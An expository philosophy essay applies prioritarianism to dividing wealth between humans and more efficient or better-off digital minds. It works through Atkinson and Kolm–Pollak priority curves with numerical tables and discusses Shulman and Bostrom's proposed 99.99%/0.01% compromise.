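# Prioritarianism and the division of wealth between humans and far better-off digital minds

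## What is prioritarianism, and why do very well-off digital minds test it?

Prioritarianism is a view in ethics about what makes one outcome better than another. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called it the Priority View in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) and stated it as "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarianism, the most similar view, ranks outcomes by their total well-being, regardless of who has it. A few philosophers and economists had worked with the prioritarian idea before Parfit, but the modern debate goes back to a lecture he gave in 1991.

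Almost all of the literature since then concerns human beings. Digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences, would be a new kind of case. Some of them might gain far more well-being than a human would from the same resources, and might also be far better off than any human. A prioritarian dividing wealth between the two groups would then have a reason to favour the digital minds, because they would gain more, and a reason to favour the humans, because they are worse off.

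### Nagel's two children

Parfit started from one of Thomas Nagel's cases. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this urgency.

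Parfit assigned numbers to the case. In the city, the children's well-being is 20 and 10; in the suburb, it is 25 and 9. A utilitarian would move to the suburb because its total is larger, 34 against 30. A prioritarian might choose the city, because the second child is much worse off than the first and would be one unit better off there. Her choice depends on how much extra weight she gives to the worse off, and she needs a formula to specify that weight.

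The standard one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) has it, gives each outcome the score

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where w₁ is the first individual's lifetime well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on through all N of them. Utilitarians add up the w's as they stand. Prioritarians first put each one through g, a function that always rises (more well-being is always better) but rises less and less steeply. Call g the priority curve. Its slope at a given level, g'(w), is the priority weight: the moral value of one more unit of well-being for someone at that level.

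Any curve of this shape makes a prioritarian theory, so prioritarianism is a family of views. Parfit thought the view itself doesn't settle how much priority to give the worse off, and that we must use our judgement. A convenient set of curves, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, sets the priority weight at w^−γ, where w is a positive level of well-being and γ (gamma) measures how steeply the weight falls as well-being rises. At γ = 0 every unit counts the same, which is utilitarianism. Ignoring constant multiples, which don't change any ranking, γ = ½ gives the square root, γ = 1 the logarithm, and γ = 2 the curve −1/w. Four of these curves rank the two moves as follows.

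| Curve | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0: w | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| γ = ½: √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| γ = 1: ln w | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| γ = 2: −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The suburb scores higher under both the square root and the logarithm, so a prioritarian need not pick the city. The suburb gives the first child five more units and the second child one fewer, and on the square-root curve a unit for the second child is worth only about one and a half times a unit for the first. The city scores higher only when the steepness is above about 1.9. A square-root prioritarian does disagree with the utilitarian when the totals are closer. If the suburb raised the first child only to 21.4, it would still have the larger total (30.4 against 30), but its square roots would add up to 7.626, just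 under the city's 7.634.

So two people who both accept "give priority to the worse off" can still disagree about a simple family decision. The same will be true, on a much larger scale, of dividing wealth between humans and digital minds.

### Two axioms

Prioritarians agree on more than the shape of a curve. Two of their axioms matter most here.

The first is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that an outcome improves when a better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person gains exactly that amount, provided the gap between them narrows and no one else is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people at levels 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving three units from the first to the second produces 7, 5, 25 and 5, which is better under the principle. A utilitarian ranks the two outcomes equally, since both total 42. The principle covers only transfers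 in which the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, so it doesn't apply if a digital mind would lose a thousand units for a human to gain one. Whether that transfer is an improvement depends on the shape of the curve.

The second axiom is separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice have no bearing on how its outcomes rank. Suppose that levels of 5, 5, 5 and 5 are better than 10, 3, 5 and 5. The last two people are at the same level in both outcomes, so if both are raised, one to 80 and the other to 30, the first outcome must still be better. Some views that favour the worse off violate separability. One of them weights people by rank, with the most weight on the worst off and less on each person above them, so moving an unaffected person up or down the order can change how much other people's gains count. For a prioritarian, a choice between two humans does not depend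 on whether a billion blissful digital minds also exist.

In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a person's claim to priority depends on her own absolute level, not on how she compares with others. This is the main difference between prioritarians and egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself. If a disaster reduced every digital mind to the human level and helped no human, such an egalitarian would have to call the result better in one respect, while a prioritarian would see only a loss. Parfit named this problem for egalitarians the Levelling Down Objection.

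Any ranking that satisfies these two axioms and continuity (tiny changes in well-being should not overturn a ranking) must be prioritarian, given three further conditions. The ranking must depend only on well-being, count any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, and treat individuals impartially. Because of impartiality, a prioritarian cannot favour humans for being human, and can give them more than a utilitarian would only because they are worse off.

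Including digital minds in the sum at all is a further step. The Stanford entry assumes that only human persons count, though it acknowledges that this is problematic because it leaves out animals. Still, prioritarianism seems to extend naturally to digital minds. Parfit argued that the view has universal scope, so if one person is worse off than another, it makes no difference whether the two share a community or know of each other's existence. That reasoning doesn't depend on what the two are made of, as long as both have well-being and we can compare it.

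### Money and well-being

Two reasons for helping the worse off are easily confused. The first is that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a millionaire, because each further dollar adds less to people's well-being as they get richer. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and utilitarians appeal to it when they argue for redistribution.

The other reason is about well-being itself. In Parfit's examples, someone who rises from 99 to 100 units of well-being gains roughly as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. A prioritarian accepts this but holds that the gain to the worse-off person matters more. Parfit called this "diminishing marginal moral importance".

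The two effects multiply. Suppose a hundred dollars would bring a poor person 0.4 units of well-being and a rich person 0.1. A utilitarian considers it four times as good to give the money to the poor person. If the poor person has a well-being level of 10 and the rich person 40, a square-root prioritarian also gives each of the poor person's units about twice the weight, which makes helping her about eight times as good. An economist who uses the logarithm of income to measure well-being has accounted for only the first effect, and may still be a utilitarian.

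Parfit also pointed out that diminishing marginal utility is a generalisation about the world and has exceptions. Sometimes the better-off person would get more out of the same resources, and then a utilitarian gives them to her and widens the gap. The declining moral weight of well-being has no exceptions, because it is part of what prioritarians believe. In most discussions of human poverty, both considerations favour giving to the worse off, so the distinction can seem academic, but it matters once there are beings who are both much better off than everyone else and much better at turning resources into well-being.

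### From utility monsters to super-beneficiaries

In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be sacrificed to it. Parfit replied a decade later that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives, though a large enough population could produce a similar result. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) returns to this exchange and argues that large numbers are only one of several ways digital minds could outdo humans.

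Shulman and Bostrom drop the word "monster" as pejorative and speak instead of a super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish this from a super-patient, a being with higher moral status than a human, whose interests would count for more than the same interests in a human. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) describes the difference as one between stronger interests and greater moral status. The idea of a super-patient is more controversial, since many people think that humans already have full moral status, which nothing could exceed. To accept that super-beneficiaries are possible, one need only make the more modest assumption that a digital mind's well-being counts as much as a human's.

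Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare. Subjective speed is perhaps the easiest to grasp. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Such a mind could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Running faster costs more because it takes more hardware, but the gains are roughly proportional to the spending until speeds approach the limits of the technology, when each further increase becomes more expensive. So a single digital mind could keep using its wealth to buy more experience in a way that humans usually cannot.

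Digital minds may also have a lower cost of living. They need no food or housing, and their hardware may become much cheaper to run than a human body. In the paper's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Let k, the efficiency ratio, be the number of units of well-being a digital mind gets from resources that would give a human one unit. If a month of either life is equally good, k is 120 in this example.

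The argument from hedonic range is more speculative. A human can lose all chance of having children in a few moments, for instance by staying in a fire, but no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable reproductive gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers would not face this constraint, and might build digital minds whose pleasures are at least as good as the worst torments are bad.

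Only the value of k matters to a utilitarian, but the route by which a digital mind reaches it can matter a lot to a prioritarian. Greater speed and more intense pleasure raise an individual mind's wellbeing, and the higher it rises, the less each further unit counts. Suppose k is 1,000, so that a small amount of resources could give the human one unit or the digital mind a thousand, and the digital mind is already a thousand times better off. On the square-root curve, each digital unit counts about one thirty-second as much as a human one, so the thousand units are worth about 32 human units and the digital mind still has the stronger claim. At γ = 1 the two claims are equal. At γ = 2 each digital unit counts a millionth as much, and the human's claim is a thousand times stronger.

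The case is different when digital minds simply need fewer resources to live than humans do. The energy in the example could sustain one mind for ten years or ten minds for one year each, and in the second case none of them need end up especially well off. If those ten minds are no better off than humans, their well-being gets at least as much weight as that of humans, and helping them takes fewer resources. Prioritarianism then protects humans no more than utilitarianism does. If the minds are worse off than humans, it favours them even more strongly than utilitarianism does.

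### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom point out that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarianism implies that, assuming everyone complies, we should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if humans are of no further use. They also warn non-utilitarians not to assume that their views avoid such problems. Suppose a state pays a universal basic income and digital minds have an equal claim to it. If the digital population grows fast, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead aims at equal benefits per person's share of the money, nearly all of it goes to the minds that live most cheaply, because the money that supports a human for a day could support one of them for a year.

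"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise. It compares three policies: (A) all resources go to humans; (B) all go to super-beneficiaries; (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

By a total utilitarian standard, C is about 99.99% as good as B if well-being rises in proportion to the resources spent on digital minds. From what the authors call an ordinary human perspective, C may be over 90% as desirable as A, even though humans get only one ten-thousandth of the wealth. This is because the authors expect digital minds to make possible many orders of magnitude more wealth than exists today. If total wealth grew to a million times its present level, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity has now. The 90% is a rough judgement with no calculation behind it, and it assumes that humans would have little use for the remaining wealth.

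Since C does so well by both standards, Shulman and Bostrom find it attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. Doing so hedges against moral error, respects people's different values, and makes sense both as a bargain and as realpolitik. They think keeping such a bargain would be harder than describing it. Humans would have to hold on to their share indefinitely while living alongside a much larger and faster population, and honouring the deal would have to remain morally permissible once the digital minds existed.

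"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" evaluates its policies by a utilitarian standard and an ordinary human one, but neither can substitute for a prioritarian standard. A utilitarian gives a unit of well-being the same weight however well off the recipient is, and the ordinary human perspective leaves out the digital minds' well-being. A prioritarian counts everyone's well-being but gives less weight to gains for those who are better off. How the split that gives digital minds 99.99% fares by that standard depends on how the weight falls as well-being rises.

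### What experts expected in 2025

How pressing this is depends partly on how likely such beings are to exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen were digital minds researchers, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will have created one by 2100.

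The questionnaire in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. It then asked them to estimate what proportion of the collective welfare of all digital minds existing ten years later would come from minds that "individually, have a welfare capacity greater than 1,000 humans". Welfare capacity here means how much a being can benefit or suffer harm in ways that matter morally in themselves.

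The most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5% according to the main text of the results and 10% according to the appendix, which is based on 45 answers. Either way, the typical respondent expected such minds to contribute little within the decade. The mean was much higher, at 23.1%, because a minority gave high figures.

Some respondents thought the engineering was too hard for the time allowed. Others saw no commercial motive, since many small systems would be cheaper and easier to manage than a few vast ones. Some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, because a larger mind might draw finer distinctions without feeling a thousand times more. A few questioned whether "a thousand times a human's welfare capacity" means anything. That doubt is the most serious for prioritarianism, because a prioritarian cannot give priority to the worse off if nobody can compare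 levels of well-being. As reasons to expect such minds, respondents mentioned faster running speeds and the lack of any obvious upper limit, and some thought that utilitarians might build them on purpose.

I would be wary of leaning on these numbers in either direction.

Caviola and Saad say that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. They also note that the sceptics said little against the published arguments for super-beneficiaries, so it is unclear whether they had rejected those arguments or never encountered them. The survey's ten-year window is short, since Shulman and Bostrom have in mind a technologically mature civilisation. The survey also asked about capacity for welfare regardless of the resources required. A mind with a thousand times a human's capacity is no more efficient than a human if it needs a thousand times the resources. A mind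 of ordinary capacity that needs few resources can be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense while falling far below the survey's threshold.

The same respondents' median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Together with their low figures for giant minds, this suggests that most of them pictured a very large population of minds, each with less than a thousand times a human's capacity and possibly not much more than a human's.

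## With a fixed population, what share would a prioritarian give humans?

For a prioritarian, it matters a great deal whether the digital population consists of many modest minds or a few giant ones. The reason is easy to see in a small model that starts with one human and one digital mind, both of whom exist whatever anyone decides, and later includes larger numbers. The figures are illustrations calculated from the model's assumptions, not estimates.

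### One human and one digital mind

Suppose a planner has 100 units of wealth to divide. The human gets r_h and the digital mind gets r_s. The human turns each unit of wealth into one unit of well-being, and the digital mind turns it into k units, so their well-being levels are

w_h = r_h and w_s = k × r_s.

Both equations are linear, so a human's thousandth unit of wealth does her as much good as her first. This is unrealistic, since humans may run out of uses for wealth, but it excludes diminishing marginal utility. Any tendency to favour the human must then come from priority to the worse off. Unless stated otherwise, k is 1,000. The priority curve belongs to the Atkinson family, with a priority weight of w^−γ.

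Now a little more wealth turns up. If the human gets it, each unit adds one unit of well-being with a weight of w_h^−γ. If the digital mind gets it, each unit adds k units of well-being, with a weight of w_s^−γ apiece. The human should have it when the first amount is larger than the second, which means when

(w_s / w_h)^γ > k.

The human gets the next unit only if the left-hand side, which is the ratio of the two priority weights, exceeds the digital mind's advantage in efficiency. Taking the γ-th root of both sides gives the break-even ratio of their well-being, k^(1/γ). At γ = ½, the digital mind must be a million times better off than the human before the human gets the next unit. At γ = 1 it must be a thousand times better off, and at γ = 2 only about 32 times.

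The test also works when the two parties already own something. If each holds 100 units, the digital mind is a thousand times better off. At γ = 2, the planner gives all new wealth to the human until she holds about 3,162 units. At γ = ½, the planner gives it all to the digital mind until it holds 100,000 units. At γ = 1, the planner splits new wealth equally. Two prioritarians who differ only in γ could therefore give the next roughly 3,000 units to different parties.

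### The best division

A planner who can divide all 100 units from scratch should keep shifting wealth towards whoever passes the test until neither does. Because the priority curve bends downwards everywhere, there is only one such point, and it is the best division. There the gap in well-being equals k^(1/γ). Since w_s is k × r_s and w_h is r_h, this means

k × r_s / r_h = k^(1/γ),

and rearranging gives

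r_h / r_s = k^((γ−1)/γ).

The human share is this ratio divided by one plus itself. At γ = 2, for example, the exponent is ½, so the ratio is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6, and the human gets 31.6/32.6 of the wealth, or about 97%.

| Steepness γ | r_h / r_s | Human share | Human's well-being | Digital mind's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarianism) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |
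| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99,900 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 90,909 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 90.9% | 90.9 | 9,091 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 96.9% | 96.9 | 3,065 |
| No upper limit | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The bottom row shows the limit of the shares as γ grows. It matches leximin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a rival to prioritarianism. Leximin gives each worse-off individual absolute priority over any group of better-off ones. It still gives the digital mind 0.1% of the wealth, because that is all the digital mind needs to be as well off as the human.

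On an Atkinson curve, the shares don't depend on total wealth. The ratio of two priority weights depends only on the ratio of the well-being levels, so if the planner had 100 million units instead of 100, everyone's well-being would be a million times higher and the percentages would stay the same. Other families of curves lack this property.

Only the utilitarian gives the human nothing. For any γ above zero, the weight on a unit of well-being grows without limit as the recipient's well-being approaches zero, so some small first amount of wealth always does more good if it goes to the human. Her share can still be tiny. On the square-root curve she gets 0.1 per cent, so little that she might not much care whether the planner was a utilitarian or a prioritarian.

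I find the loss of well-being under the γ = 2 division harder to accept. Moving to it from an equal division raises the human's well-being by about 47 units and lowers the digital mind's by about 47,000. Total well-being falls to 3,162, when it could have been 100,000. Even with 97% of the wealth, the human is still about 32 times worse off than the digital mind.

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise under which humans keep 0.01% of resources. According to the formula, this is the best division at γ = 3/7, or about 0.43, if there is one digital mind per human and k = 1,000. Anyone who gives more priority than that to the worse off would find the human share too small. This conclusion does not hold if the digital population is large.

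### Why the answer turns at γ = 1

In the formula, k is raised to the power (γ−1)/γ, which is negative when γ is below 1 and positive when it is above. Greater efficiency therefore shrinks the human share in the first case and enlarges it in the second. If k rises from a thousand to a million, the human share falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% at γ = ½, stays at 50% at γ = 1, and rises from 96.9% to 99.9% at γ = 2.

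To see why, give each party the same wealth, r, and ask what another unit is worth in the digital mind's hands. It buys k units of well-being. But the digital mind is already at level k × r, so each of those units has a weight of (k × r)^−γ. Multiplied together, these come to

k × (k × r)^−γ = k^(1−γ) × r^−γ.

A digital mind's efficiency, k, affects both the size of the benefit it receives and how well off it already is. Doubling k doubles the benefit but reduces the weight that benefit gets. If γ is below 1, the weight falls by less than half, so the digital mind's claim gets stronger. If γ is above 1, the weight falls by more than half, so the claim gets weaker. If γ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

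When γ is above 1, a digital mind that learns to use wealth better receives less of it but still gains well-being. At γ = 2, the thousandfold improvement in efficiency cuts its wealth from about 3.1 units to 0.1, yet its well-being rises from 3,065 to about 99,900. The human gains slightly too, from 96.9 to 99.9, because the digital mind can now do very well on less. At γ = ½, the same improvement takes away nearly all the human's wealth. In this model, then, humans benefit from more efficient digital minds only if γ is above 1.

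Small differences in γ near the turning point change the human share greatly, so a planner who can say only that γ is "around one" has little guidance on how to divide the wealth. With k at 1,000, the human share is 32% at γ = 0.9 and 65% at γ = 1.1. With k at a million, the shares are 18% and 78%.

Economists met the same turning point long before anyone applied it to digital minds. Sheshinski and Weiss (1979), in *Inequality Within and Between Families*, considered parents who divide money between two children of different ability. In their simplest version, a child's utility equals ability multiplied by the money spent on the child, and one version of the parents' objective adds up a concave function, v, of each child's utility. That is the present model with ability in place of k. They noted that greater ability makes spending on a child more productive but also lowers the weight that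 the child's utility gets, so that the outcome is ambiguous. In general, spending on the abler child becomes more valuable as ability rises when

v′(u) + u × v″(u)

is positive, and less valuable when it is negative. Here v′ is the slope of the curve and v″ is the rate at which the slope changes. On an Atkinson curve the expression equals (1−γ) × u^−γ, which changes sign at γ = 1.

### Arrow's question about public spending

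Governments face the same problem as parents, but with people they don't know. The most obvious case is education, where some pupils learn more than others from the same teaching. In *A Utilitarian Approach to the Concept of Equality in Public Expenditures*, Kenneth Arrow (1971) asked what equality in public spending should mean. He distinguished equality of inputs, or what the government spends on each person, from equality of outputs, or what each person gets out of it.

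Hare and Ulph (1979), in *On Education and Distribution*, consider how to divide a fixed amount of public money among people who differ in their ability to benefit. They report that under the best policy the more able end up with higher earnings and consumption, but that it is uncertain whether they also receive more education. If the government puts enough weight on equality, it should spend more on the less able.

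The table above shows both halves of that result. At every finite steepness the digital mind ends up better off than the human, while its share of the wealth can be anything from nearly everything to almost nothing. The first half doesn't require an Atkinson curve. Sheshinski and Weiss proved it for parents who treat their children symmetrically and prefer balanced outcomes to lopsided ones. Their proof works by swapping the two levels of well-being. Suppose the planner left the digital mind at 10 units of well-being and the human at 20. An impartial planner would be just as happy with the levels exchanged, but the exchange saves wealth because the digital mind needs less of it to reach 20. With k at 1,000, the original arrangement costs 20.01 units of wealth and the exchanged one costs 10.02. The planner could spend the difference on making both better off, so the original arrangement can't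 have been the best.

Arrow presented his approach as utilitarian, though the formula gives so much to those who benefit less. A utilitarian can favour slow learners in Hare and Ulph's version because education there produces income, which has diminishing marginal utility. In the digital case, k already measures well-being, and a utilitarian counts each unit of well-being equally, so she cannot use Arrow's reasoning to favour a human who competes with a super-beneficiary.

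In *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, the political scientist Benjamin Page (1979) explains that if people differ in their capacity for enjoyment, a classical utilitarian would give the money to those who can enjoy it most, even if this meant depriving disabled people to enrich playboys. A critic had called this "predatory utilitarianism". Page's remedy was to imagine someone choosing how to organise society without knowing which person in it she will be. She might want to avoid the risk of a miserable life even if that lowered her average prospects, and Page thought this aversion could go beyond the ordinary diminishing utility of income. This applies a second curve to utility itself, with the shape of a priority curve, though Page based his on risk and Parfit did not. Page thought the curve should stop short of the extreme at which only the worst outcome counts, but did not say where.

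Page also warned that rewarding people for their capacity to enjoy things gives them a reason to exaggerate it. Owners of digital minds would likewise have a reason to exaggerate how efficient their systems are if the planner's γ were below 1, and to understate it if γ were above 1.

Education differs from the digital case because a government can tax the income that education produces and share it out. Cremer, Pestieau and Racionero (2011), in *Unequal wages for equal utilities*, point out that in models of this kind, a government that can redistribute income should usually concentrate education on the most able, because they produce the most income. Hare and Ulph describe the extreme version, in which the government allocates education to maximise total consumption and then divides that consumption equally. Nobody can tax a digital mind's bliss and hand it to a human, so Arrow's original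 problem, in which the planner gets one chance to divide the money, fits the division of wealth meant for consumption better. But digital minds may also be better than humans at producing further wealth. A prioritarian with a high γ might then let them control most of the capital for a time, provided humans could count on their share of what it earned.

### Adding numbers

Now let there be N_h humans and N_s digital minds. Everyone within a group is alike, so the best division treats the members of each group equally. The comparison between any one human and any one digital mind is the same as before, and the ratio of their individual shares is still k^((γ−1)/γ). To get the ratio of the two groups' total wealth, R_h and R_s, multiply by the ratio of their numbers:

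R_h / R_s = (N_h / N_s) × k^((γ−1)/γ).

With k at 1,000, the human share of all the wealth is then as follows.

| Digital minds per human | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.1% |

At γ = 2, the two groups have equal wealth when there are about 32 digital minds for each human. With a million per human, each human still gets about 32 times as much as each digital mind, but humans as a group get only 0.003% of the total, about a third of the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave them. The share a γ = 2 prioritarian would give humans falls below 0.01% once there are more than roughly 316,000 digital minds per human.

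A steeper curve can't outweigh numbers this large. Even a planner who gave absolute priority to the worst off would give each human only k times as much wealth as each digital mind, because that ratio equalises their well-being and any more would make the humans better off. So once there are more than k digital minds for every human, the digital minds get more than half of the wealth on every Atkinson curve. Only a view that gives priority to worse-off groups could avoid this result. Its formula has the same form as the one for two individuals.

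As with Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, a tiny percentage need not leave humans poor if the economy grows enough. If humans own everything today, a 0.003% share would leave them as rich as they are now once total wealth has grown about 32,000-fold. How an individual human's wealth compares with a digital mind's matters less to her than whether the economy has grown enough to support that many digital minds comfortably. Still, a group with only 0.003% of the wealth might struggle to keep it.

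### Efficiency and headcount are different claims

David Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two reasons why digital minds might have a strong claim to resources. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, he observes that they define a super-beneficiary by individual efficiency, even though their list of ways to create one begins with the ease of copying software. A huge digital population would probably have most of the world's well-being, but that wouldn't make any one of its members efficient. Mathers adds that it also wouldn't show that digital minds as a group get more well-being than humans do from a given amount of wealth. He allows that the passage on copying may simply be in the wrong part of the paper. His own *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* lists efficiency and numbers separately.

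For a utilitarian in this model, a larger number of digital minds does not by itself strengthen their claim to wealth as a group. A hundred units of wealth produce 100,000 units of well-being whether one digital mind has them all or a thousand share them. For a prioritarian, larger numbers do strengthen the group's claim, because spreading the wealth over more individuals leaves each with less well-being, so further gains to each count for more.

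A human might share the world with one digital mind that is a thousand times as efficient as she is, or with a thousand digital minds that are each exactly as efficient as she is.

| View | One digital mind, k = 1,000 | A thousand digital minds, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0% | Any share is equally good |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| γ = 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| γ = 2 | 96.9% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is the same on every prioritarian curve, since 1,001 equally efficient individuals should each get 1/1,001 of the wealth. Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish efficiency from numbers, which would do no harm on the square-root curve, where the two happen to be interchangeable. At γ = 2 it would do a lot of harm, because the human would get nearly all the wealth when sharing with one digital mind a thousand times as efficient as her, but almost none when sharing with a thousand digital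 minds that are each as efficient as her. Either case could loosely be described as one where the digital side has a thousand times her capacity to benefit.

Digital minds may be hard to count. Shulman and Bostrom mention in a footnote that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person, or might only be another instance of the person it was copied from. Suppose the thousand equally efficient minds are all copies of one another. If they are separate people, the human gets 0.1% of the wealth. If they are one person, whose well-being is the sum of what all the copies experience, there are only two people and the human gets half. A prioritarian therefore has to decide whether the copies are separate people before dividing the wealth, whereas a utilitarian does not, because total well-being is the same either way.

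## How much does the share depend on the shape of the priority curve?

Apart from leximin's, every share worked out so far comes from an Atkinson curve, on which the priority weight falls by the same percentage for each 1% rise in well-being, at every level. Prioritarianism requires only that the weight keep falling and never reach zero. A planner may think it falls steeply among humans and slowly among beings far above them, or the other way round. When the other party is a digital mind, the share depends mostly on the part of the curve above the well-being of any human, and nobody has practice making intuitive judgments about lives that good.

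### Five planners who agree about humans

This example again has one human and one digital mind, with 100 units of wealth and k at 1,000. Suppose no human has ever had more than 100 units of well-being, which is also the most the human could reach here. Five planners all use γ = 2 up to that level, so they would settle every dispute between humans the same way. Above 100, their priority weights fall at different rates.

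As before, each planner shifts wealth until the human's priority weight is exactly k times the digital mind's.

| How the weight falls above 100 | Human share |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2% |
| By 0.5% for each 1% rise in well-being | 17.0% |
| By 1% for each 1% rise | 61.8% |
| By 2% for each 1% rise, as below 100 | 96.9% |
| By about 2% for each further unit | 99.6% |

The planner in the top row is a utilitarian about gains above 100, so that row is only a limiting case of prioritarianism. But a planner whose weight fell extremely slowly above 100 would choose almost the same division. The shares range from 3% to nearly everything, even though all five planners would make the same judgements about human lives.

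Philosophers who have chosen priority curves carefully have generally had human lives in mind. Lumer's *Prioritarian Welfare Functions* (2005) compares several families of curves on a scale where 0 is a life no better than never having lived and 1 is an extremely good life that few people in a society attain. He wants a curve to behave well between these points and "a bit" outside them. He notes that incomes can reach 100,000 times the mean, whereas the highest levels of well-being stay far below ten times the mean. That is reasonable for humans, but a digital mind a thousand times better off than a human is far outside the range he considered.

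### When greater efficiency weakens a claim

On an Atkinson curve, a more efficient digital mind has a weaker claim to wealth if γ is above 1. The same reasoning applies to any curve at each level of well-being. When k rises by 1%, the mind's claim gets weaker if the priority weight falls by more than 1% for a 1% rise in well-being, and stronger if the weight falls by less. Sheshinski and Weiss's condition for parents is equivalent, though it isn't expressed in percentages.

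If both parties hold 50 units of wealth and k rises gradually from 1 to 1,000, the digital mind climbs from level 50 to level 50,000. Its claim grows wherever the weight falls by less than 1% for each 1% rise in level, and shrinks wherever the weight falls by more. Whether its claim ends up stronger than the human's depends on the average rate of fall over the whole climb, with each doubling counted equally. Only the first of the roughly ten doublings, from 50 to 100, lies within the human range. Even a planner who uses γ = 2 for humans will therefore favour the digital mind at k = 1,000 if the weight falls by less than about 0.89% for each 1% rise above level 100.

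### Ratios and gaps

Economists often use a different family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, in which the priority weight is e^(−α×w). The weight falls by the same percentage for each extra unit of well-being, and α (alpha) sets that percentage, which is about 2% when α = 0.02. Multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number never changes how an Atkinson planner ranks two outcomes, while adding the same amount to everyone's well-being never changes how a Kolm–Pollak planner ranks them. The Kolm–Pollak property could be an advantage if nobody knows where the zero of well-being lies.

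Setting the ratio of the weights equal to k gives a fixed gap between the two parties:

w_s − w_h = ln k / α.

At α = 0.02 and k = 1,000, the gap in well-being is about 345 units, however much wealth there is. If there are 100 units of wealth, the human gets 99.6 and the digital mind 0.4, giving them well-being levels of about 100 and 445. If there are 10,000 units, they reach about 9,990 and 10,335. As wealth grows, the gap becomes trivial relative to their levels, and the human share approaches k/(k+1), or 99.9%, the share that equalises well-being.

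A smaller α delays this result but doesn't prevent it. At α = 0.0001, a unit of well-being for someone at level 100 has 99% of the weight of a unit for someone at zero, so among humans this planner is almost a utilitarian. She gives the digital mind all of the first 69 units of wealth, then splits the rest about a thousand to one in the human's favour. The human share is 31% when there are 100 units to divide, 93% when there are 1,000, and 99.2% when there are 10,000. The share rises because, on these curves, each 1% rise in well-being lowers the weight by α × w per cent. Once well-being exceeds 1/α, that drop is more than 1%, and it keeps growing as well-being rises.

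Lumer prefers exponential curves like these for humans, partly because of how he judges two choices. In the first, two people are either both at 0.1 on his scale, or one is at 0.3 and the other at 0. He thinks the unequal outcome might be slightly better, because 0.1 is already a very poor life and 0.3 is a good one. The second choice doubles every level, so both people are at 0.2, or one is at 0.6 and the other at 0. Now equality seems better to him, because the first person's gain no longer justifies reducing the other's modest life to misery. An exponential planner can make both judgements, but an Atkinson planner cannot, because doubling every level leaves her ranking unchanged. Lumer concedes that the example is a limiting case and that prioritarians need not judge this way. He also objects that on root curves, such as the square root, the weight becomes infinite at zero even when the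 planner gives little priority to the worse off.

The exponential curve that Lumer uses as an illustration gives a unit 19 times as much weight at 0 as at 1, which is a moderate amount of priority between the worst and best human lives. But on the same curve, a unit for a human at 1 has about 320 billion times the weight of a unit for a digital mind at 10. With k at 1,000, a planner using this curve would let the digital mind get ahead of the human by only about 2.3 times the distance between 0 and 1.

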